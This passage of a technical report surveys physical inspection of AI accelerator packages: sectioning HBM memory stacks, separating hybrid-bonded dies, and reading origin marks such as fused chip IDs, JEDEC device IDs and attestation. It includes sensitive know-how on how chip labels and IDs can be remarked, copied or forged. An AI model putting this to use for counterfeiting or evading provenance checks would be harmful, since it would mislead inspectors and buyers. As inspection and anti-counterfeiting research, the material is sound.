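over a horizontal distance L. The table applies these formulas to a 40 µm memory die in a stack 10.5 mm long and 720 µm tall.

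| Angle | Width of the strip from one die | Depth reached across the stack |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 2.3 mm | 183 µm |
| 2° | 1.1 mm | 367 µm |
| 4° | 0.57 mm | The whole stack |
| 30° | 0.08 mm | The whole stack, within 1.25 mm |

An angle of about 4 degrees is therefore the shallowest that shows every die in one sample. At that angle, each layer appears about 14 times wider than it is thick, so a metal layer 0.5 µm thick appears as a strip 7 µm wide. The analyst can view part of every level in the stack from above without removing the dies one by one.

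Grinding the ramp removes about half the stack, including almost all of the top die, but leaves most of the base die. It exposes only a narrow strip of each die's circuitry, so it will probably miss a marking elsewhere on the die. Thickness measurements are also less reliable than in a vertical section, because an error of 0.2 degrees in a 4-degree ramp changes every result by about 5 percent.

TechInsights' *Samsung K4C6E1K6MB 3rd Gen. 16Gb HBM2E DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* includes electron microscope images of an angled grind, along with vertical sections and X-rays, of memory from an Intel Xeon Max processor. The report concerns the design of a single die, so the grind probably ran through that die's layers and not the whole stack. The technique works well for this because an analyst who has already separated one die can grind at a much shallower angle.

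An ion beam can also cut diagonally. Thermo Fisher Scientific describes this method for 3D NAND, a type of flash memory with many layers of cells in one die. The beam cuts at more than 28 degrees while an electron microscope photographs the cells along the slope. The 2023 HBM study introduced diagonal sectioning at the scale of a whole package.

The steeper cut destroys far less of the stack. At 30 degrees, cutting a strip 100 µm wide through all 720 µm removes about 0.045 mm³, which would take roughly 19 hours at the xenon beam rate ZEISS published. But each layer appears only twice as wide as it is thick. The steeper cut is a good way for an inspector to sample all the dies while keeping most of the stack, though grinding shows more of the circuitry.

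### Removing the dies one at a time

To see the whole area of a die inside the stack, the analyst has to remove the dies above it. *Method and system for decapsulating a multi-chip package*, an older patent application by Massoodi and Mahanpour, proposes mechanically removing at least part of the upper die in a two-die package to reach the one below. In a 12-layer HBM stack, the analyst would have to repeat the process 12 times to reach the base die from above.

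The analyst fixes the stack to a rigid support and levels it. If the memory dies are mounted face down, the analyst first grinds away the plain silicon on the back of the top die, then switches to gentler polishing or etching and photographs the transistors and wiring as they appear. Below the wiring are the microbumps and polymer, then the back of the next die. The process gives a full view of each die but leaves nothing of it to examine later.

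Leveling is critical because the dies are so thin. If a stack 10.5 mm long tilts by a quarter of a degree, one end is 46 µm higher than the other, which is about the thickness of a memory die. The grinder can then reach the second die at one end while part of the first remains at the other. A slight bow in the stack has a similar effect. Even a careful analyst may destroy one die to get a clean view of the next.

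The top die is the easiest to examine because its back is already exposed and it is thicker than the others. TechInsights' public summary of the GH200 memory doesn't identify which of the eight dies the firm extracted, but the top one would have been the obvious choice.

The base die is easiest to reach from below, after the inspector has removed the interposer. The memory dies above it stay in place as support. If the package has two stacks, the inspector could open one from the top and the other from the bottom, though the two may come from different batches.

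### Why thin dies break when lifted

Lifting a thin die off, instead of grinding it away, tends to crack it before the joint beneath it opens. Bending stiffness increases with the cube of thickness, so a 40 µm die is about 16 times easier to bend than a 100 µm die of the same size.

*Coupled Excitation Strategy for Crack Initiation at the Adhesive Interface* (2023), from Shantou University in China, analyzes this problem in chip assembly. After a manufacturer cuts up a wafer, the chips sit on adhesive tape. A needle pushes up from below while the machine holds the surrounding tape down, until the tape starts to peel away at the edge of the chip. If the stretching of the tape is ignored, the energy available to open each unit of area is

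G = (P / b)(1 − cos θ)

where P is the pull of the tape, b its width and θ the angle between the tape and the chip. Peeling starts when G reaches the strength of the adhesive.

A thin chip bends down with the tape, so the tape pulls away from it at a smaller angle than from a thick chip, which stays nearly flat. The researchers simulated chips 2 mm long and found angles of 16.6 degrees for a thickness of 100 µm and 11.7 degrees for 30 µm. The tape pulled about 44 percent harder on the thinner chip, but by the formula above it supplied about 28 percent less energy to the joint.

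The 100 µm chip began to peel at a safe stress, but the 30 µm chip reached 455 megapascals (MPa) without peeling. The researchers put the safe limit for silicon that thin at 345 MPa, where they expected a 1 percent chance of fracture. Lifting the chip a hundred times more slowly reduced the stress only to 451 MPa.

Better support was far more effective. When the researchers replaced the needle with a flat plate and pressed a matching plate on top, the chip began to peel at a stress of 99 MPa. With a plate half as long, the stress was 243 MPa. These results come from simulations, with the adhesive strength based on measurements.

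An HBM die would be considerably harder to lift. It is about five times as long as the simulated chip, and the material beneath it is permanent, whereas dicing tape is designed to release. Solder joints also connect it to the next die. An inspector could glue a rigid plate across the whole die to keep it flat, but the force would then have to break the joints over a large area almost at once instead of peeling them open from one edge. The die might break first, or the stack might open at a different gap.

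Future dies may be a little thicker. TrendForce reports that the height limit may rise to about 900 µm, which could reduce the need for extremely thin memory wafers. With 7 µm gaps, the dies in a 16-layer stack of that height would average 46 µm instead of 39 µm, making them about 1.6 times stiffer. If manufacturers use the extra height for 20 layers, however, the dies would average 36 µm, which is thinner than 39 µm.

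### Film and molded underfill

The polymer between the dies affects how a stack comes apart. Samsung uses a non-conductive film, while SK hynix uses molded underfill. Judging by their composition and dimensions, the two probably respond differently to plasma, chemicals and grinding, but none of these studies tested them side by side.

Suppliers give some idea of what the films contain. CAPLINQ's *Advanced Packaging* specifies that films used in stacked memory contain more than 40 percent silica by weight, in nanometer-sized particles. By comparison, SK hynix's molding compound contains 77 percent filler, with particles up to 3 µm. Guino and Bai's *3D Packaging Technologies Benefit from Proven Underfill Protection to Secure Long-Term Reliability* describes films from the adhesives company Henkel that are 12 to 52 µm thick and suit dies thinner than 50 µm. The film becomes thinner as the assembler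 presses the dies together. Neither supplier says which memory contains its products, so an inspector shouldn't assume that Samsung's film is the same.

Oxygen plasma burns polymer and leaves silica behind, so a film with less silica should leave less crust for the water bath to remove. But Samsung's 7 µm gaps are narrower than the 15 µm gaps in SK hynix's HBM3, which makes it harder for oxygen to get in from the side. In a die 9.5 mm wide, the distance from the nearest edge to the middle is almost 700 times the height of Samsung's gap and more than 300 times the height of SK hynix's, so etching from the side is impractical for both. Once the analyst has ground away the die above, plasma can reach either material directly, and the layer is thin enough that the difference in etching speed should hardly matter.

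Chemicals have the same problem reaching the middle of the gap. CAPLINQ's films cure by a free-radical reaction, unlike the usual epoxy molding compounds, so the two materials may dissolve at different rates in the same recipe and may need different treatments. An inspector should test the recipe on a small piece of the stack first.

During grinding, the heavily filled compound should wear more evenly with the silicon because it is mostly hard silica. A softer film may wear away faster and leave the edge of a thin die unsupported, where it can chip. Film also adds more boundaries that can separate. Samsung's moisture tests suggest that alternating wet and hot steps, such as grinding with water and then etching with plasma, is particularly risky. Drying the stack thoroughly between steps is a simple precaution.

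The difference also affects how much stress the dies are under before anyone opens the stack. ServeTheHome reports from SK hynix's 2026 talk that film bonding is more sensitive to warped dies than molded underfill is. A die that the assembler forced flat may spring back when the analyst removes its neighbor, so remeasuring the surface after each removal is worthwhile for both types of stack.

HBM4 still uses microbumps, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*, so these comparisons should remain relevant for it. SK hynix lists 16,148 microbumps under the base die of its HBM4.

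### Studies of ordinary stacked packages

Researchers have published more about opening ordinary stacked packages, in which thin wires usually connect the dies at their edges, than about opening HBM stacks. Their findings on thin silicon are useful for HBM, but those on the connections are less so.

In *Decapsulation of 3D multi-die stacked package*, Kor, Liu and colleagues (2015) tried to reach each die in a stack of four while keeping it intact. They explain that combining laser, mechanical and chemical methods can expose a large, thin die, but that the package warps and dies crack in the process. An inspector faces the same trade-off with HBM, and Micron's stack has three times as many memory dies.

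The follow-up from Singapore, *Sample Preparation for Deprocessing of 3D Multi-Die Stacked Package* (Kor, Liu and Gan, 2020), describes how to prepare an exposed 100 µm die for delayering within the stack. Working on the die in place makes sense because the dies underneath support it. An inspector should probably do the same with HBM, even though delayering one die puts the next at risk. The public abstract doesn't give a success rate, and HBM dies are less than half as thick, so success at 100 µm is only weak evidence that the same preparation would work on HBM.

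Acid causes a different kind of damage in stacks. 3D InCites' *Artifact-Free Decapsulation of 2.5D and 3D Advanced Packages* (2021) explains that the top die and its wires are easily overexposed, because the acid reaches them first and keeps attacking them while it uncovers the lower dies. The article promotes a competing plasma method, but engineers at the chipmaker onsemi encountered a similar problem.

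Balabbo, Yabut and colleagues (2026), in *Innovative Decapsulation Methodology for Multi-Stacked Die Devices*, describe onsemi's method for opening packages with three levels of dies. A laser first cuts a cavity in the molding compound, and acid then removes what is left. The team systematically varied the settings to find the best combination. The method reduced acid exposure by 98.9 percent, which would shorten a ten-minute etch to about seven seconds. It also eliminated damage to the bond pads and made tests of the wires' strength more reliable.

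The large gain comes from removing a thick layer of compound over the dies. In an accelerator, the top of the memory stack is usually bare already, and a laser can't clear the gaps between dies without cutting through the silicon. The onsemi method might help remove compound from the sides of a stack. It left bond pads undamaged, but that doesn't show whether microbumps inside HBM would survive.

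Wire-bonded stacks are also easier to separate than HBM, because an analyst can cut the wires at the edge, leaving only adhesive holding the dies together. In HBM, the solder joints are between the dies, where a tool can reach them only from the side or by going through a die. The warnings about warping, cracks and long exposure to acid still apply well to HBM, but evidence that a method leaves every die in a wire-bonded stack intact does not show that it would do the same in HBM.

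### Telling old cracks from new ones

An inspector who finds a cracked memory die needs to know whether the crack was there before the examination, because an old crack might help match the stack to an earlier scan or show that someone had previously removed the stack from another package. Cracks made during the examination are only a sign of rough handling.

*Backside Analysis–Driven Root Cause Confirmation of Sample FA Cases* (2026) presents several cases of cracked dies in stacked packages. By examining the stacks from the back, the analysts could distinguish original cracks from ones they had caused, and the paper recommends making this a standard step. The public summary doesn't describe the packages or explain how the analysts confirmed their findings, so it supports backside examination in general more than any specific test.

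Part of the check can be non-destructive. Li's slides, *Fault Isolation and Failure Analysis Approaches for Advanced Packaging*, include an infrared image that shows internal cracks through the back of a die. Li also warns that lasers can cause thermal damage and that the results of mechanical polishing depend on the operator.

With HBM, an inspector can photograph the top die this way after removing the lid, but that die's metal wiring will hide most of the dies below. The inspector can repeat the photograph each time grinding exposes the back of another die. A crack in the first image of a die could have formed while the die above was being ground away, particularly if it lines up with a scratch or starts at a ground edge. An acoustic scan taken before the package was opened may help show whether the crack was already there, but only if the scan reached that depth.

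## Bond tests and etching studies of hybrid-bonded dies

The dies in a current HBM stack are hard to separate, but they at least have solder and polymer between them. AMD's MI300 accelerators also contain hybrid bonds, which have neither, between their compute dies and the larger dies underneath. X-rays can show these bonds, but an inspector who wants to see the surfaces on either side will probably have to destroy one of the dies.

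### How the bond forms

The manufacturer starts with two surfaces of copper pads set in an insulator, usually silicon dioxide or silicon carbonitride (SiCN). Polishing makes each surface flat to within a few nanometers and leaves the copper slightly lower than the insulator. A plasma then makes the surfaces reactive. The plasma and a water rinse cover the insulator with hydroxyl groups (one oxygen and one hydrogen atom each), according to *A Novel, Automated Measurement and Analysis Technique for Bonding Energy* (Tuchman, Hoshino and colleagues, 2024), a study at the equipment maker Tokyo Electron.

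When the two surfaces touch at room temperature, the insulators stick weakly. Heat makes the joint permanent. Pairs of hydroxyl groups react and release water, leaving silicon-oxygen-silicon bonds like those in glass. The copper expands more than the insulator around it, so the pads rise, touch and grow together. Zsolt Tokei of imec, a chip research institute in Belgium, describes the same sequence in Semiconductor Engineering's *Metrology Under Pressure*.

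A copper pad 1 µm deep grows only about 5 nm taller when its temperature rises by 280 °C, or somewhat more because the insulator keeps it from expanding sideways. If polishing leaves the pads much too low, they may never meet. Kottur and colleagues at the University of Florida warn in Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2026) that even small differences in height can leave voids, which may later cause the dies to separate.

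A good hybrid-bonded joint has no solder to melt. Its copper melts at 1,085 °C, a temperature that would destroy the dies, and lower heat helps form the bond. Tuchman and colleagues found that wafers needed at least two hours at 200 °C to reach a stable bond strength.

The joint also has no polymer to dissolve. Oxygen plasma doesn't remove silicon dioxide. Hydrofluoric acid does, but it also dissolves the oxide that insulates the wiring in both dies. In any case, the joint is almost impossible to reach from the side. *Analysis of Post-Bonding Crack-Induced Double Cantilever Bending (PDC-DCB) Method* (2025) puts its thickness at 10 nm at most. In a die 9.5 mm wide, the middle of the joint is 4.75 mm from the nearest edge, almost half a million times that thickness.

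### The blade test

Engineers measure the strength of a bond as the energy needed to open a given area of it. In the usual test, they push a thin blade between the beveled edges of two bonded wafers. A crack runs ahead of the blade until the bent silicon can no longer supply enough energy to extend it. The crack is shorter when the bond is stronger, so engineers locate its end with an infrared camera, which can image through the silicon.

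For two wafers of equal thickness, the bond energy is

γ = 3 E t_b² t_w³ / (32 L⁴)

where E is the stiffness of silicon (its Young's modulus), t_b the thickness of the blade, t_w the thickness of each wafer and L the length of the crack. This gives the energy for each new surface. A crack creates two surfaces, so the energy needed to open the joint is G = 2γ.

Tuchman and colleagues tested pairs of oxide-coated wafers over eight months and found an average γ of 3.31 joules per square meter (J/m²), so G was 6.62 J/m². At that G, a 100 µm thick blade would open a crack about 12 mm long between wafers 775 µm thick, taking silicon's stiffness as 169 gigapascals.

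Because the formula contains the fourth power of the crack length, misreading that length by 0.5 mm would change the result by about 16 percent. The Tokyo Electron software locates the end of the crack to within 0.05 mm, which reduces this error to less than 2 percent.

Moisture can also make the bond appear weaker than it is, because water breaks the strained silicon-oxygen bridges at the tip of the crack and the crack creeps forward (Chip Scale Review, 2024). Some researchers prevent this by testing in a dry glovebox, while Tuchman and colleagues take their reading in the first five seconds, before the effect becomes noticeable.

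The blade needs a beveled wafer edge, so it can't test the center of a wafer or a die bonded to a wafer. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Bonding Crack-Induced Di-Cantilever Bending (PBC-DCB)*, describe an alternative developed mainly at Southeast University in China. They sawed bonded wafers into strips 40 mm long and 5 mm wide, and used a laser to cut a notch 1.5 mm deep along the joint. They then glued a steel nut to each side and pulled the nuts apart. On the same kind of wafers, the results were within 5 percent of those from the blade test.

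### Is the bond stronger than the silicon?

Zheng and colleagues give the fracture energy of solid silicon as 2.5 J/m². Most of the bonds in these studies took more energy than that to break.

| Bonded material | Energy to open the joint, G | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Deposited silicon dioxide | 2.45 J/m² | Zheng and colleagues |
| SiCN | 2.87 J/m² | Zheng and colleagues |
| SiCN, nitrogen plasma | 2.93 J/m² | *Analysis of Post-Bonding Crack-Induced Double Cantilever Bending (PDC-DCB) Method* |
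| SiCN, oxygen plasma | 3.53 J/m² | *Analysis of Post-Bonding Crack-Induced Double Cantilever Bending (PDC-DCB) Method* |
| Thermally grown silicon dioxide | 6.62 J/m² | Tuchman and colleagues |

The two results for silicon dioxide differ by a factor of 2.7. The oxides were different, and the heat treatments may have been too. Some of the gap could also come from definitions, because "bonding energy" means γ in some papers and G in others, and these differ by a factor of two.

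Bond strength also depends on the plasma treatment used in manufacturing. Chip Scale Review reports that a stronger plasma raised the bond energy from 3.08 to 4.1 J/m². Kim, Nguyen and Choa (2022), in *Enhancement of the Bond Strength and Reduction of Wafer Edge Voids*, got the strongest bonds with oxygen plasma, whereas Tuchman and colleagues found nitrogen better for oxide and oxygen better for SiCN. An inspector therefore can't infer an accelerator's bond strength from the type of insulator alone.

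Still, by these figures, a crack needs about as much energy to follow the joint as to enter the silicon beside it, and sometimes more. Prying is therefore risky, because a crack that enters the silicon can destroy the circuitry the inspector wants to see.

Separation is still possible. In about 30 sets of experiments, Zheng and colleagues separated roughly 70 percent of the samples with weaker bonds at the joint when the notch was within 5 µm of it. For bonds stronger than silicon, the notch had to be within 2 µm for the same success rate. An inspector would need similar precision on the edge of a die inside a package, where there is much less room to work.

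Even a good notch may not guide a crack into the joint on something as small as a die. In the *Analysis* paper's SiCN tests, part of the crack started between the silicon and the SiCN coating, and measurements became steady only after the crack had grown about 15 mm. An HBM die is about 10 mm long, so the crack could reach the far side before it settled into the joint.

### Bending a die until the joint opens

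The die also has to survive the bending. If an inspector peels a die of thickness t from a rigid base, the stress at the surface of the die when the joint begins to open is approximately

σ = √(6EG / t)

For bond energies between 2.87 and 6.62 J/m², the bending stress would reach 65 to 98 MPa in a logic die 0.7 mm thick and 270 to 410 MPa in a memory die 40 µm thick. Researchers at Shantou University who simulated the peeling of thin chips put the safe limit at 345 MPa for silicon 30 µm thick. If the crack stayed in the joint, the logic die could therefore probably withstand the bending, but the memory die might still break.

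These calculations are for plain silicon. A real die has many layers of wiring between the silicon and the bond, and any of them may be weaker than the joint. Zheng and colleagues tested this indirectly by depositing a SiCN film with deliberate defects. The crack left the joint and ran through the film at several depths. Prying apart two working dies could similarly tear the wiring off one and leave pieces of it stuck to the other.

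The tests in the table also used wafers without copper pads, and Zheng and colleagues expect that copper's ductility could divert a crack. Tuchman and colleagues did test wafers with copper pads, which were 0.5 µm wide at a 1 µm pitch and covered about 20 percent of the surface. In the AMD Ryzen processor scanned by Dreier and Hållstedt, the bonds were 1.5 µm wide at a 9 µm pitch, so copper covered only about 2 percent. If the MI300's pads are similar to the Ryzen's, its joint is nearly all insulator, and the tests without copper are a better guide to its strength than one might expect.

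Moisture might help an inspector separate the dies, since it weakens the joint under stress and has much less effect on silicon. Slowly wedging the dies apart in humid air could therefore make the crack more likely to stay in the joint. But water also weakens the oxides in the dies' own wiring, so the method should be tested on scrap parts first.

### Consuming one die to reach the other

It is more dependable to sacrifice one die and record it while removing it. The analyst grinds down the back of the upper die, as when thinning a die on an interposer. An etch that attacks silicon but not oxide then removes the remaining silicon and stops at the insulating layers. The analyst then removes the wiring layer by layer toward the bond with the lower die.

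The oxide compensates for uneven grinding because the etch removes it much more slowly than silicon. Suppose the etch removes silicon 50 times faster than oxide, and the remaining silicon is 10 µm thicker on one side of the die. While the etch removes the extra silicon, the exposed oxide on the thin side loses about 0.2 µm. Grinding alone can't correct the unevenness this way. The oxide loss could still damage the finest structures, so the analyst should grind as evenly as possible first.

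Since the etch can also destroy the transistors, an inspector who wants to identify the manufacturing process should cut a small cross-section of the upper die beforehand, or leave part of it unetched.

*Microwave Induced Plasma Etching for Selective Organic and Silicon Deprocessing*, the Intel and JIACO study presented in October 2026, describes a suitable etch. Oxygen and argon remove polymers, and adding CF4 removes bulk silicon. The process preserved copper pads and silicon dioxide, the two materials that make up an oxide-based hybrid bond. The program of the International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis (2026) lists Peng Li, a senior failure analysis engineer at Intel, as an author.

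This result seems to conflict with earlier tests in which CF4 damaged the surfaces of chips and an interposer. The material probably explains the difference. Without ions striking the surface, fluorine attacks silicon much faster than it attacks silicon dioxide, but the layer it stripped in some of those tests may have been silicon nitride. SiCN could behave differently from both, so an inspector should find out which insulator the bond contains before relying on the etch to stop there. The study's summary doesn't give etch rates or mention hybrid-bonded accelerators, so it is stronger evidence for the chemistry than for the complete procedure.

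Work at imec gives more direct evidence that bonded connections can survive the removal of the silicon above them. In the same 2026 issue of Electronic Device Failure Analysis, Kristof Jacobs describes test wafers with long chains of hybrid bonds, which engineers use to look for manufacturing defects. The analysts removed the top wafer's silicon above a chain, then scanned the chain with a violet laser while measuring its electrical properties.

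In one chain, laser heating changed the resistance at a faulty connection. In another, which was completely broken, the laser changed the capacitance only on the side still connected to the instrument. Cross-sections confirmed both faults. The measurements indicate that removing the silicon had not destroyed the chains. However, these were unpackaged test structures on wafers, and there was no need to preserve a second die full of transistors.

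Removing the silicon also allows sharper images, because analysts can use light with shorter wavelengths than infrared. Jacobs calculates a resolution of 176 nm with violet light and an oil-immersion lens, though the lens has to be within 100 µm of the surface. The imec team made room for the lens by printing thin silver electrodes that moved the electrical contacts to the edge of the chip. An inspector who only needs photographs doesn't need these electrodes.

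### Reaching circuits in flash memory from the back

Control circuits can also be buried in 3D flash memory. In some chips, the manufacturer places them under the memory array. In others, it makes the circuits and the array on separate wafers and bonds them together. An analyst who starts from the memory side has to get through a deep stack of cells to reach the control circuits.

*A Direct Backside Approach Failure Analysis in High-Layer-Count 3D Flash Memory* (2026) describes starting from the back of the chip instead. The analysts used an ion beam to make marks through the silicon, aligned with the layout on the front. They then located the suspect circuit from the back with an infrared microscope and thinned the silicon there.

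Under an electron microscope, a piece of metal looked darker than it should have, a sign that it had lost its electrical connection. A thin section examined at higher magnification showed a malformed connection and a partial void in the metal. The method cut analysis time by about 30 percent.

The marks would also help in an accelerator, because they let an analyst find the same spot from both sides. But the summary discusses both flash designs without identifying which one the failed chip used, so it shows that analysts can find a tiny defect in buried circuits from the back, but not necessarily across a hybrid bond. The circuits also lay just beyond the silicon the analysts removed, so reaching them didn't require removing a whole die.

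### Accelerators that contain hybrid bonds

*The Quest for 3D Hybrid Bonding* (Vardaman, 2025), a presentation by the president of the consulting firm TechSearch International, lists AMD's MI300 and MI325 among products with hybrid bonds. Both use TSMC's SoIC-X process to stack logic dies. One version stacks three CPU dies and six accelerator dies on four input/output dies. Nvidia's GH100 has a single GPU die, so it doesn't need hybrid bonds between logic dies.

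AMD puts the compute dies on top so that heat can leave through the back of their silicon. This also lets an inspector grind one compute die from above and keep the other eight in case the first attempt fails. To see the bonded face of a compute die, the inspector has to work from below and destroy one of the four larger input/output dies. These four carry nine compute dies in total, so removing one input/output die should expose the faces of two or three compute dies.

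There is much less public evidence from actual accelerators than from test wafers. AMD engineers have published the spacing of the bonds in the MI300A, and TechInsights has published a floorplan analysis of the MI300X processor. But analysts can photograph a floorplan while destroying the dies one at a time, so this analysis doesn't show that anyone has lifted a bonded die off intact. The bond energies come from blank wafers, the electrical tests after silicon removal come from imec's test structures, and the approach from the back comes from work on flash memory.

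Ordinary products could help close this gap. Vardaman reports that AMD's desktop processors with stacked cache memory also use SoIC-X, originally with about the same bond spacing as the MI300A. An inspector could practice on several of these for much less than the price of one accelerator. Image sensors from Sony, Samsung and TSMC also contain hybrid bonds, but manufacturers usually make them by bonding whole wafers, so they are a poorer substitute. Neither the processors nor the sensors would warp the way a large package does.

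### Hybrid bonding in HBM

Memory makers have postponed hybrid bonding, so the stacks in current accelerators still have microbumps. They had considered hybrid bonding for HBM4 because it removes the gaps between dies and allows taller stacks. Vardaman cites an SK hynix comparison in which hybrid bonding shortened the connections in an eight-layer stack by a total of more than 100 µm. This is consistent with the company's HBM3, whose eight gaps add up to 120 µm.

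The industry standards body JEDEC then raised the height limit, which left enough room for 16 layers with microbumps. Semiconductor Engineering adds that hybrid bonding is expensive and makes testing harder. One bad die can ruin the whole stack, but a test probe can scratch a pad or leave particles on it, and the pads have to be extremely clean when they are bonded.

Hybrid bonding works in development. Samsung has demonstrated a 16-layer stack, according to Vardaman. Zafar reports in *SK hynix Verifies 12-Die Hybrid Bonded HBM Stack* that SK hynix has verified a 12-die stack but won't disclose its yield, the share of stacks that work. The company is still trying to raise that yield enough for mass production.

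Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that in August 2026 SK hynix was mass-producing 12-layer HBM4 and customers were testing 16-layer HBM4. Jaesik Lee, a packaging executive at the company, did not expect hybrid bonding to be ready for the next version, HBM4E, which leaves HBM5 as the earliest possibility.

헤럴드경제 미주판's *HBM 수율·수명 충족해야 하이브리드 본딩 도입* (2026), an article in the US edition of a Korean business newspaper, reports that in September another SK hynix executive, Kim Ji-hoon, set out the company's conditions for adopting hybrid bonding. Kim called a yield of 90 to 98 percent and a lifetime of three to five years non-negotiable. If the yield refers to complete stacks and only bonding can fail, reaching even 90 percent requires each bond to succeed 99.1 percent of the time in a stack with 12 bonds, and 99.5 percent of the time in a stack with 20.

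TechNews 科技新報's *三星混合鍵合 HBM 延至 2029 年，瞄準輝達 Feynman 平台一次亮相* (2026) relays Korean industry reports that Samsung's volume production of hybrid-bonded HBM could slip to 2029 or 2030, in time for Nvidia's Feynman GPUs. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix rethink hybrid bonding timeline for next-gen HBM*, reports that the near-term case for hybrid bonding has weakened. Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, writes that cost and process control could delay the technology past the introduction of HBM5.

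The dates are uncertain because they rest partly on unnamed industry sources, but the reports all suggest that the earlier expectation relayed by TrendForce, a gradual start between late 2026 and 2027, was too optimistic. For the next few years, an inspector is much more likely to find hybrid bonds between logic dies than between memory dies.

When hybrid-bonded HBM arrives, it will lack the film or molded underfill that now helps identify who stacked the memory. Inspectors will have to grind through it die by die, though the solid joints should support thin silicon better than polymer does. Semiconductor Engineering reports that companies are also considering hybrid-bonding memory dies face to face in pairs, then connecting the pairs with microbumps. An inspector might be able to separate such a stack into pairs, but the circuitry of both dies in each pair would still face the hybrid bond.

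## Marks and physical signatures of origin, and what destroys them

Some evidence of origin is a deliberate label, such as a part number on the lid or a serial number stored in a die. The rest is a by-product of manufacturing, such as the spacing of memory cells or the texture of a sawn edge. Labels are easier to interpret, but most are easier to fake.

A factory prints thousands of dies through the same photomasks, the plates that define the pattern of each layer, so anything in that pattern is the same on every die. Only something added later, such as a serial number, can identify a particular die.

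### Print on the board, lid and substrate

A guide from Nvidia (2023) explains where to find the serial number and bar code on an H100 card, on a sticker on the rear plate, and how to read the serial number electronically. If the printed and electronic numbers differ, someone may have replaced the sticker. Even if they match, the inspector learns little about the dies, because the number belongs to the card and a repair shop could have put a different GPU package on it.

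Print on the package can include a model name, a revision, and date or lot codes. TechInsights lists one Hopper package as GH100-888K-A1, where A1 is probably the revision. A lot code narrows the search to a batch, and a printed serial number can identify one unit. But anyone with a laser engraver can replace this print. *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (Talukder, Menon and colleagues, 2019) lists remarking and forged documents among the ways that counterfeit memory enters the supply chain. A forger can also copy a valid code from a genuine part, so finding the code in the manufacturer's records doesn't prove that the part is genuine.

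Memory stacks may have no readable print, because grinding during assembly, as in Samsung's process, would probably erase any shallow mark on top. An inspector should still photograph the tops of the stacks after removing the lid, before cleaning off the thermal material.

### Identifiers stored in the dies

Chipmakers can write an identifier into a die by blowing tiny fuses, usually before the die is cut from the wafer. *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, by nacicankaya, describes a standard form of this identifier, the electronic chip ID, which typically encodes the wafer lot, the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through the chip's JTAG test port without opening the package, if the manufacturer has left the port accessible.

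Public documents show that some companies store this information. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a 64-bit number that the company programs during its first test of the device and that contains the lot, wafer and coordinates. Linux code from Nvidia for its Tegra processors lists fuse fields for the vendor, factory, lot, wafer and coordinates. An inspector could use the factory code to identify directly where the die was made. Tegra processors are much smaller than data-center GPUs, but Nvidia probably stores similar information in both.

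Some electronic codes identify only the model. AMD's *Versal HBM Series Data Sheet* (2024) lists an IDCODE for each type of device. Every unit of the same type and revision has the same code, so checking it can show that a device was relabeled as a different model but can't distinguish two genuine units.

Talukder and colleagues call chip IDs susceptible to tampering, while nacicankaya considers them very hard to alter. An attacker with electrical access can blow more of the fuses that store the ID but can't restore a blown one, so most changes would damage the ID rather than set it to a chosen number. Writing an arbitrary number would require opening the package and rebuilding the circuit with an ion beam. The fuses protect much less against a dishonest factory, because a counterfeiter who makes a new chip can program it with a copied ID, and the original manufacturer can program any ID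 it likes.

Memory stacks have their own identifiers. JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015) defines an 82-bit register called DEVICE_ID. These are its most useful fields for an inspector:

| Field | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 4 bits | Codes for Samsung, SK hynix and Micron |
| Manufacturing location | 4 bits | A code chosen by the manufacturer |
| Manufacturing year | 8 bits | Number of years since 2011 |
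| Manufacturing week | 8 bits | Week of the year |
| Serial number | 34 bits | Unique to each device |
| Stack height | 1 bit | Eight layers, or four or fewer |

A stack made in week 20 of 2024 would have 13 in the year field and 20 in the week field. The 34-bit serial number has about 17 billion possible values. Few other pieces of evidence identify the maker, the date and the individual unit together. The location code is less useful, because the inspector needs the manufacturer to explain it. A single bit can't describe a 12-layer stack, so later editions of the standard must record height differently. The inspector should use the edition that applies to the memory.

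JEDEC also lets manufacturers give each memory channel a separate ID. If each channel is on a single die, these IDs might distinguish the dies within a stack.

To read the register, the inspector needs a powered stack and something to operate its test port. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, reports that HBM has had this port, called IEEE 1500, from the first generation through HBM3. ASSET InterTech's *How 3D stacks are being tested today* explains that HBM has no JTAG controller of its own, so the neighboring logic die has to supply the control signals. If that die is dead or missing, the inspector can't read the memory's serial number in the normal way.

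It may still be possible to read the register after removing the memory stack. Under the 2015 standard, the test port can start working after 0.7 milliseconds of stable power, before the memory has finished initializing. If the stack's bumps were in good condition, a laboratory could in principle connect the port's 15 signals, a reset line and the power supplies to a custom fixture. This would be delicate work, and none of the public teardown summaries mentions it, so reading the register before opening the package is far safer.

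Cryptographic attestation is harder to fake than a number that anyone can read and copy. The chip uses a secret key to sign a report about itself, and software checks the signature. Nvidia offers this as proof that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic firmware. Attestation doesn't show which factory made the chip or whether anyone declared it, and it requires a working chip.

A repair can make a GPU fail attestation without any tampering. In an advisory on some Hopper GPUs, Nvidia explains that its diagnostics can permanently disable a faulty HBM3 channel by blowing fuses, which changes the measurements that attestation relies on. An inspector who finds a mismatch should check the repair history before suspecting that someone replaced the memory.

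### Names and codes patterned into the dies

Many dies have a design name, company logo or copyright year in their metal, and individual layers often have small mask codes with revision letters. These marks can identify the design and its version. A die can't be older than its masks, so a revision letter can also give an earliest possible date if the inspector knows when the company introduced that revision.

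The name on a die may differ from the name on its package. TechInsights' *SK hynix H5CGD8MHBD-X021 D1a EUV 24Gb DDR5 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* identifies the die inside that package as MDHD5C21001. An inspector who searches only for the package's part number could miss a match, so a reference list should contain both names.

Changing these marks on a finished die would require an ion beam and would probably leave visible damage. A company that can manufacture the chip could copy them more easily, since copying the whole layout copies the names too. The names identify the designer, which for a GPU is usually not the manufacturer.

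Even for memory, where the designer and manufacturer are usually the same, the marks may not reveal which plant made the chip. Talukder and colleagues note that a company can send the same layout file to several plants. Their sample included seven Samsung memory modules with the same part number, four from China and three from the Philippines. Those countries may be where workers assembled the modules, which is another reason not to treat the country on a label as the origin of the silicon.

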